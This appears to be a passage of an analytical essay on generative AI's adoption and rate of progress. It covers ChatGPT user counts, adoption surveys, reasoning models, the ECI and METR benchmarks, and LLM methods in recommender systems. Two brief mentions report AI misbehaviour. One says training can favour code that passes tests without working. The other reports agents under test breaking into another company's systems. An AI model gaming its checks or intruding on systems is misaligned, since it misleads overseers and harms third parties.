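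Accounts of the UBS research differ. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives 57 million users by the end of December and says the total "likely" reached 100 million a month later. Wodecki (2023), who had a note from UBS, reports 123 million in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*. Thirteen million daily visitors would add up to 100 million different people in a month if each visited on about four days, but only 50 million if each visited on eight.

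UBS compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. The TikTok and Instagram figures came from another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, according to a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News. Even if the estimate of ChatGPT's users were double the true number, ChatGPT would probably still have grown faster than either, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

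### Weekly users since 2023

OpenAI's own figures count people who use ChatGPT in a week. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, collects them:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
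| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

OpenAI added 550 million weekly users in the year to October 2025 and about 400 million in the following year. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. It took eight months longer. Growth then picked up again, and a product manager at the company claimed that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in 60 days (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI*). This may have been a brief burst, because OpenAI's figure in December 2026 was still "more than 1.2 billion" (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). More than 100 million people were paying, roughly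 8% of weekly users, so free access still accounted for most of the use.

Comparisons with earlier services depend on the start date used. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. The longer figure starts with Facebook's launch at Harvard in 2004, and the shorter one probably starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Facebook also counted monthly users, an easier target than weekly ones. ChatGPT reached a billion sooner, but Facebook's billion was a much larger share of the people online, who numbered about 2.5 billion when it reached that mark in 2012, compared with roughly 6 billion in 2025.

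### A survey that copies an old question

Companies' user counts can't show what share of a population uses LLMs. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 to measure this. Their questions covered all generative AI, including image and video generators, but ChatGPT was the product respondents named most often.

The survey runs online every quarter, with about 5,000 respondents. The panel is not a random sample, so the researchers recruit people to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and income, then weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. They modelled their questions, such as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", on a government survey that began asking in 1984 whether people used a computer for their job.

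Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, give the share who use generative AI for any purpose:

| Quarter | Share of adults aged 18–64 |
|---|---|
| 2024, third | 44.6% |
| 2024, fourth | 46.3% |
| 2025, first | 48.0% |
| 2025, second | 51.9% |
| 2025, third | 54.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 55.9% |
| 2026, first | 57.9% |
| 2026, second | 61.8% |

The share rose by about 10 points a year. A straight line from the first value to the last stays within 1.6 points of every value in between, which is close to the sampling error expected with 5,000 respondents. The series shows no sign of a lasting increase in the pace.

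Adoption was faster before the survey began. Use of generative AI among Americans went from very little to 44.6% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then rose by only 17 points in the next 21 months. Some slowing is natural because fewer non-users remain. But the rate of adoption fell even among non-users, since 17 points is only 31% of the people who were not yet using generative AI in August 2024. The pattern looks like a sudden start followed by steady growth.

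#### Why the first figure was 39.4%

The paper's first version, which the St. Louis Fed published in September 2024, put adoption at 39.4% in August of that year. The later figure for the same month is 44.6%. The earlier surveys began with a question about whether respondents had heard of generative AI, and anyone who answered no skipped the remaining questions about it.

In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to the old version of the survey, which asked whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. The others were asked about use first. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Use among people who had heard of it was similar in both groups, so the old version had missed some users. The researchers suspect that some people said no to get through the survey faster. Adjusting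 for this raised the 2024 results by 5 to 6 points.

This correction assumes that the old question had the same effect a year earlier, which seems reasonable because the share of people who said they had heard of generative AI had barely changed. Comparing the original 39.4% with the 54.5% of a year later would mix the two versions and overstate the rise as 15 points instead of 10.

### Faster than the PC and the internet?

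Bick and colleagues measure adoption of each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. The table uses the figures from before the correction.

| | Generative AI after two years | Computers after three years | Internet after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39% | 20% | 20% |
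| At work | 27% | 25% | no data |
| Outside work | 34% | 5% | no data |

Generative AI spread faster overall than either of the other two technologies, but its lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. At work, the two spread at about the same speed. The October 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, says that adoption at work was "as fast as" that of the PC, while the 2026 journal version says it was faster. With the correction, use of generative AI at work was about 31% in late 2024, six points above the figure for the PC, although generative AI had had a year less to spread.

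The start dates are too imprecise for a gap of that size to show much. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers were already on sale, would make the adoption of computers look slower. The 1984 question also probably counted people who worked at terminals of older mainframe computers. If the count for generative AI began in June 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, the 44.6% would be a result after four years. Internet adoption went from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, or about 36% in its fourth if growth was even. Generative AI would still be ahead, but by much less.

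The larger problem is cost. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and an internet user in 1997 needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT ran on computers and phones people already owned, so it spread quickly partly because the PC and the internet had spread before it. Arvind Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study", according to Fortune's *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* (2024). He and Sayash Kapoor later argued that the comparison with PCs does not account for the difference in price or for how little many people use generative AI.

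### From 18% of firms to 78% of employment

Other surveys give very different answers about use at work. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve, compares three of them at the end of 2025:

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
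| Atlanta Fed | Share of employment at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed | Share of employment at firms that use LLMs | 54% |

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but 56% of employment. Suppose all of these firms and a tenth of smaller ones use AI, and half the employees at each of those firms use it themselves. Surveys could then correctly report that 11% of firms use AI, that 61% of employees work at a firm that uses it, or that 30% of employees use it themselves.

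The wording of survey questions can also affect measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Under the old wording, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. Under the new wording, it was about 18% by December. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159% from the old series to the new. Joining the two series produces a sharp rise in AI use in late 2025 that mostly reflects the change in wording.

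Allen thinks some of the remaining differences may depend on who answers each survey. About one in ten firms in the Census survey say they don't know whether they use AI. Senior executives, who answer the Atlanta Fed's survey, may feel pressure to report that their firms use it.

### How often, and for what

A person who uses ChatGPT twice a month counts as an adopter, just like one who uses it all day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job and 35% had done so in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every working day. At the end of 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used it during 1% to 7% of all working hours. The same researchers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of working hours, based on workers' own estimates.

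Including private use, nearly 90% of users use these tools every week but only a quarter do so every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Since 62% of adults used them in May 2026, about 15% of adults were daily users. For use at work, the same page reports that two surveys show continued growth towards 50% of workers, while another shows a decline.

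Use inside firms is often limited as well. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) covers firms in and around seven states. Of those firms, 34% said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, 25% were only testing it, and 11% did not use it at all.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they did with generative AI. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one out of six. For individual tasks, adoption exceeds 20% in two out of five and reaches 70% in none. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least half of workers use AI for fewer than 3% of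 tasks.

Workers use generative AI most for analysing data and writing, and least for manual work and dealing with people in person. Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility and liability may limit its use in care and safety, as they probably did with new kinds of risk score. Workers who use generative AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, which suggests that people learn how it works and then look for further uses. If so, workers could keep using it for more tasks even after the number of users levels off.

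This breadth is better evidence of a difference in kind than the user counts are. The people in these surveys use the same few products in accounting, teaching, law and hundreds of other occupations, though no developer built a separate model for each.

### Chosen use and use by default

YouTube's neural recommender reached more than a billion people because Google added it to a site they already used, while ChatGPT took nearly four years to attract a billion. Raw user counts therefore favour systems that a company switches on for its existing users.

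Surveys, by contrast, tend to undercount use because they capture only what people recognise as generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that respondents may leave out tools built into other products, such as autocomplete. Similarly, a survey asking people whether they use a recommender system would probably miss most YouTube users.

LLMs can also reach people who did not seek them out. In May 2024 Google began placing summaries written by an LLM above some American search results. Less than a year later it said that 1.5 billion people a month were seeing them. ChatGPT, by then more than two years old, had about 500 million weekly users. The technology was similar, so the difference in reach reflects Google's existing audience more than how much people wanted an LLM.

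Comparing the two kinds of adoption requires separating a person's decision to use YouTube or ChatGPT from the company's decision about which model that person gets. OpenAI chooses the model as freely as Google does. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people had a new model within days. That switch is comparable to YouTube's introduction of a new recommender, while the growth of ChatGPT is comparable to the growth of YouTube or Facebook as a service.

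Among earlier language-model products, Google Translate is the most comparable to ChatGPT, since both were free and people chose to use them. Translate launched in 2006 and had more than 500 million users after ten years, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users after 28 months. The companies may have counted users differently. Some of ChatGPT's advantage also came from launching when most of the world already had internet access, whereas little more than a billion people were online when Translate launched.

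## Reasoning models and agents since 2024

ChatGPT succeeded by making an existing kind of model easy to use. The next big change was in how developers trained the models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A year later, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

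### Training on results

InstructGPT learned from a network that predicted which answer a person would prefer. Reasoning models also learn from checks that need no human judge. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, writing out its working each time, and two reach the right answer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, training makes every token of the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (the score minus the average), and every token of the wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems the model solves only some of the time. YouTube's 2018 recommender was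 trained on the same principle, with watch time as the reward.

Training does not require anyone to grade the intermediate steps. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more common. Checking can matter a great deal in long problems. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time finishes without an error in 36% of attempts. If it learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 61%.

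Writing out its working also lets a model do more computation before it answers. A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so one that writes 2,000 tokens before answering does about 2,000 times as much as one that answers in a single token. The model can use its earlier results as well, because they are part of the text.

The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. Bengio and colleagues say such improvements came largely without bigger training runs.

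### Is it still a next-token predictor?

A reasoning model produces text exactly as GPT-3 did, one sampled token at a time. Even the quantity that training adjusts is the same. Pretraining raises

ln p(token | text so far)

for each token that a person wrote. Reinforcement learning raises

A × ln p(token | text so far)

for each token that the model itself wrote, where A is the attempt's score minus the average. When A is negative, this lowers the token's probability.

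Training a model to get correct results changes what its probabilities mean. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. If 60% of the replies on a web forum say 10 cents, the best possible predictor of that forum gives 10 cents a probability of 60%. Training on results pushes the model towards 5 cents, however few people write it. After that training, the model's probabilities are a poor forecast of what people on the forum will say.

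A reasoning model still generates its output by predicting the next token, but developers have trained it partly for what that output achieves. Pretraining remains essential because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed. Reinforcement learning also favours any output that passes the check used in training, including code that passes the tests without working as intended.

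### From answers to actions

An agent is a language model in a loop with software tools. A program gives the model a task and a description of the tools, which might include one for opening files and one for running code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. To fix a bug, the model might open a file, run the failing test, change a line and run the test again, repeating steps as needed until it writes that it has finished.

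An agent loop needs no new kind of model, because each request is only a string of tokens. But it does let developers train models in a new way, by rewarding the final state of the files the agent worked on instead of a single written answer.

In older systems, people decided in advance how a prediction would be used. Google's auction multiplied it by a bid, and a hospital compared it with a threshold. An agent chooses its next step from a far wider range, and its developers do not always want the step it chooses. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This ability to choose steps is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind than a higher test score would be, because no measure of click prediction or translation tested whether a system could carry out a piece of work.

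### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so no single test covers many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one score per model. Epoch AI explains the principle most fully for an index of mathematics tests, where it models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula again has the same form as Google's click model. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The ECI does much the same with whole benchmarks, using models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to put the two on the same scale. Epoch AI sets that scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a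 2024 model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

This scale measures progress in odds. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 73% and 88% of a test. The yearly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 15, but the odds of success grow by the same factor each year, from 1 to 2.7 to 7.3, so an index of this type would rise in a straight line.

#### The break in 2024

Epoch AI calculated scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit rises 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024, and 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the near-doubling is uncertain, but some acceleration is likely. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one by the Bayesian information criterion in about 80% of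 cases.

Models released in 2026 provide a fairer test, because Epoch AI did not use them to choose the date. The record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's later analysis, with data to September 1, 2026, fits a line with a slope of 14 points a year to the record-setting reasoning models and one with a slope of 6 to the others. The faster line gives 165.3 for September 3, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. The faster pace had therefore lasted about two years, with no clear sign of a further increase on this index.

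#### How big was the jump?

The ECI has enough earlier data for AI Impacts' formula. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of 3.3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 0.23 years later:

(136.6 - 130.0) / 3.3 - 0.23 ≈ 1.8 years

A ten-year jump would have required a score of about 164, which no model reached until September 2026.

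The size of the jump depends somewhat on the data used. Epoch AI revises old scores whenever it recalculates the index, and in the edition where o1-mini scores 136.6, GPT-4 scores 126.2, which makes the jump 2.0 years. If the earlier rate was instead 8.3 points a year, as in the two-line fit, the jump shrinks to about seven months.

The full version of o1 followed in December 2024 and scored 142.7 on the ECI, another 1.6 years ahead of the old rate of 3.3 points. Under AI Impacts' rule, two surprises in a row mean a faster period has begun. The ECI therefore shows progress speeding up, with only a small jump at the start.

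#### What the extra points cost

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on the same base as V3, an ordinary language model released the month before. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train and R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, so R1 scored 6.6 points higher with about 18% more training compute.

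A larger training budget is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain. However, R1 also writes much more text before it answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Part of the gain comes from these thousands of extra tokens, which users pay for with every question.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of mostly software tasks. The shortest are single steps that take a person a few seconds, and the longest are research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR uses the time a person needs as the measure of a task's difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model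 succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

A model with a long horizon can still fail often on tasks of that length. METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the success rate falls along the usual S-shaped curve with each doubling of task length, these figures imply that the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones.

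They also show that length is only part of what makes a task hard. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The actual figure was less than a third of that, so it must have failed at many short tasks for other reasons.

METR revised its task set in January 2026. The first three values below come from the older set, and the last two include a later correction.

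| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
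| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The growth rate depends heavily on where the series starts. These are the doubling times from METR (2026)'s January data:

| Starting from | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The table slightly overstates the acceleration. The horizon barely grew between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a series that begins in 2024 leaves out a slow year and includes only the faster growth that followed. Growth measured from 2023 includes that year and is still much faster than the long-run rate. METR adds that it did not re-test the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so an exact comparison over the whole period isn't possible.

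In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Before the correction, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central value, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The series therefore cannot be used to determine whether progress sped up or slowed down after early 2026.

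### How firm is the break?

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress sped up on the first three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models, but not on the WeirdML index. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

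One would expect this pattern from training on checkable results. The three metrics that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. Progress in writing, teaching or giving advice may not have sped up at all, which these metrics would not show.

#### The choice of scale

The same test results could show a different change of pace on a different scale. The ECI treats equal multiples of the odds as equal progress, but the results don't require this choice. In its first analysis, Epoch AI also compared its two lines only with a single straight line and left a smooth exponential curve for later work. The analysis therefore could not distinguish a break from a gradual acceleration.

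Time horizons are less open to this objection, because a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task. Epoch AI's first analysis also found a break in time horizons, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That is considerably smaller than the 85% to 90% acceleration it found for the ECI.

#### A slow year in both series

The two series also share a weakness. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the ECI record rose by less than a point and the horizon stayed at four minutes. The ECI record had climbed quickly before then, from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 three months later and 125.8 for GPT-4 a year after that. The rate of 8.3 points a year before the break therefore averages a steep climb and a near standstill.

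The evidence that 2024 was a return to an earlier pace is weak, because few benchmarks cover the oldest models. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Gopher's from 82 to 110. The slow year appears in both series because both depend on the same few leading models, so they aren't independent evidence for a break.

METR's *Featured Research* describes a study of nine benchmarks in areas such as science, robotics and self-driving, where time horizons grew at rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling METR originally found. This is good evidence that the long trend extends beyond software, but not that the later acceleration does.

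#### A break before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI's best estimate dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the 90% interval ends on August 19, more than three weeks before that release. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the fit seems to date it too early.

One reason a fitted trend can bend too early is that two lines that meet cannot represent a jump. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. In September 2024 the reasoning line is already about 4.7 points above the other, and if extended backwards it meets the other in early February. Forcing the lines to join therefore tends to put the bend before September, even if nothing changed until then.

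One score may also have the wrong date. The first analysis lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, a record set just after the fitted break. The later edition lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Moving the point to September would probably make the fitted break later too.

Neither correction proves that reasoning models were the cause. Developers were also doing more reinforcement learning in general and letting models use more computation per answer, and these changes could have begun to help before OpenAI called a product a "reasoning model".

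### Has progress sped up again?

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, with access to internal data and staff, investigating how much the company's models were speeding up its research. It published the investigation on November 5, the date METR's *Updates* gives for its companion review of Anthropic's risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

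METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, and faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments to finish.

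This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year, because the two measures cover different models. METR included systems that Anthropic had not released, while Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could also be read as showing a step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own fit put that model 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was back near the line.

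Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a road map. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make later growth look faster by comparison, a problem that also affects the break of 2024.

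### A break inside the LLM era

The clearest measured change of pace is between one generation of LLMs and the next, not between LLMs and earlier systems such as click models, risk scores and Google's older translators. This is partly because the extended ECI begins in December 2021 and METR's series in 2019, too late for either to show a break between LLMs and the systems before them, however large it was.

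The acceleration in these series still matters for anyone who dates the discontinuity to GPT-3 for its breadth or to ChatGPT for its adoption, because neither model began it. Adoption also did not speed up along with capability. The share of American adults using generative AI kept rising by about 10 percentage points a year while the ECI's slope nearly doubled.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the faster progress, is older than LLMs. Google used it on a translation network in 2016, but readers found the results no better. That network could only translate, and its reward was a rough measure of how closely its wording matched a human translation. By 2024 developers had models that could attempt almost any problem in mathematics or programming, and exact checks for which attempts had worked. This use of reinforcement learning depended on the general model that GPT-3 had introduced.

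## Language-model methods inside advertising and recommendation

Engineers have since put the methods behind LLMs into click models and recommender systems, which helps test whether the methods themselves broke the trend in language. If they did, they should also produce a break in these older systems.

Recommenders can borrow three things from LLMs: the transformer architecture, steady improvement with more computation, and knowledge learned from text. Companies have borrowed them in different combinations, which helps to show what each one contributes. Nearly all the results below are the companies' own figures, which outsiders can't check. A gain on past data is also weaker evidence than a gain in a live test, because the two had often differed at Bing and YouTube.

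### A user's history as a sequence

Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe what they call a generative recommender, which Meta uses on several of its services. It treats a person's history much as a language model treats a sentence. Suppose someone has seen these posts, in this order:

1. a bread recipe, which she liked
2. a football clip, which she skipped
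3. a knife review, which she watched to the end
4. a cake recipe, which she has not yet responded to

Each post and each response is a token. The network ranks a post, such as a cake recipe, by estimating the probability of every possible response to it, given the earlier posts and responses. It finds candidates to rank by predicting which post the person will next respond to positively.

YouTube's 2016 system ignored the order of a user's recent videos and relied on hundreds of hand-designed features. Meta's older models also used features such as a person's past click-through rate on a topic. The generative recommender drops these features because a large enough network can infer them from the sequence of a user's actions.

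Training also takes less computation. The older method made a separate example of every post shown, so a network that used the whole history would have to reprocess that history for each example. Like an LLM, the new network makes a prediction at every position in a single pass.

Meta changed the transformer's attention mechanism for use in recommendation. Suppose one user has watched two cooking videos and two other videos, while a second has watched 200 of each. Ordinary attention weights add up to 1, so if each cooking video has a relevance score of 1 and each other video has a score of 0, cooking gets 73% of the weight for both users. Meta's version, called HSTU, adds up the relevance without forcing the total to 1. The second user's total is therefore 100 times larger, which preserves some information about how strong the interest is.

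### What Meta gained

Zhai and colleagues measured ranking accuracy by normalised entropy, which is a model's log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. They measured candidate selection by hit rate, which is how often the model's top 100 included the post a person went on to choose. The live results cover the main "engagement" and "consumption" events that Meta tracks.

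| Use of the new model | Result on past data | Live engagement | Live consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts | Normalised entropy 2.7% lower for engagement, 2.5% lower for consumption | +12.4% | +4.4% |
| Adding a source of candidates | Hit rate 36.9%, compared with 29.0% for the old model | +6.2% | +5.0% |
| Replacing the main source of candidates | Same model | +5.1% | +1.9% |

These are large gains for a mature system, which hundreds of people had built over several years. Zhai and colleagues call their results a potential "ChatGPT moment" for recommendation.

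The offline results did not predict the live ones well. By Meta's rule of thumb, lowering normalised entropy by 0.001 improves the main live measures by about 0.5%. The new ranking model lowered it by 0.0137 for engagement and 0.0197 for consumption, which would imply live gains of about 7% and 10%. The actual gains were 12.4% for engagement and 4.4% for consumption.

HSTU's design probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. In a smaller offline test, an improved transformer of the kind used in LLMs came within 0.0008 of HSTU on engagement and 0.0017 on consumption. An ordinary transformer failed to train reliably for ranking. HSTU was also 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the improved transformer, which matters when ranking posts for billions of people.

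#### A curve that keeps falling

Meta's older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. For ranking, Zhai and colleagues fitted the curve

normalised entropy = 0.549 - 0.0053 × ln(C)

where C is the training computation per day, in units of 10^15 operations. Every doubling of C lowers normalised entropy by about 0.0037, nearly four times the amount that Meta considers significant. The trend held over a thousandfold range of computation. The largest model's training, counted over a year, came close to the total for GPT-3.

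This formula differs from the scaling laws for text, but it also lets a developer estimate in advance how much more computation will improve predictions. With little computation, however, the older models could do better because of their handmade features. The new method's main advantage was therefore that it could use much more computation to improve its predictions. Under the fifth criterion, Meta's gain came partly from using more computation, but the old design would have improved little with the same amount.

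### Semantic IDs at YouTube and Kuaishou

Meta's recommender still needs a separate entry for each of a vast number of posts, while an LLM uses a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens that stays the same after training. A semantic ID reduces this difference by describing each item with a short series of codes, so that similar items share some of them.

Suppose a video's content could be summed up in one number, 7.3. A program first chooses the nearest value from a list containing 0, 5 and 10, which is 5. This leaves a remainder of 2.3. The program then chooses the value nearest to that remainder from a second list containing -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, which is 2. The video's ID is (5, 2). A related video at 6.2 gets (5, 1). A model that has learned something about the code 5 can apply it to both videos, even if nobody has watched the second one yet.

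*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube does this with long lists of numbers that represent a video's words, images and sound. The first code has 2,048 possible values, the second 1,024, the third 512, and so on. The first three codes alone allow about a billion combinations from only 3,584 tokens. Training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together.

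PLUM is a version of Google's Gemini that recommends videos by writing their IDs. Its engineers started with a trained language model, added the codes that make up the IDs to its vocabulary, and continued training it on equal parts viewing histories and text about videos. They then trained it to produce the ID of the next video a user clicked, favouring clicks that scored well on a handcrafted measure of value. PLUM uses beam search to write several IDs, as Google's 2016 translator did to write sentences. More than 95% of the IDs it writes match a real video.

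In the live test, YouTube added PLUM's suggestions to its existing pool of candidates. For a fair comparison, it gave its best older model the same number of extra places:

| Live change from using PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate on the recommendation panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

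People clicked on PLUM's suggestions 42% more often than on the older model's for long videos, and 33% more often for Shorts. The change across the whole service was far smaller, because PLUM is only one of several sources of suggestions and a separate model still ranks the results. The 42% figure alone would therefore make the improvement look like a discontinuity.

PLUM trains on about 250 million examples a day, compared with several billion for the older model, and needs less than 55% as much computation. That figure probably excludes the computation used to train Gemini. Making PLUM bigger helped at first, but a version that used 3 billion parameters per token did no better than one that used 900 million, possibly because the larger model had seen less data and trained in smaller batches.

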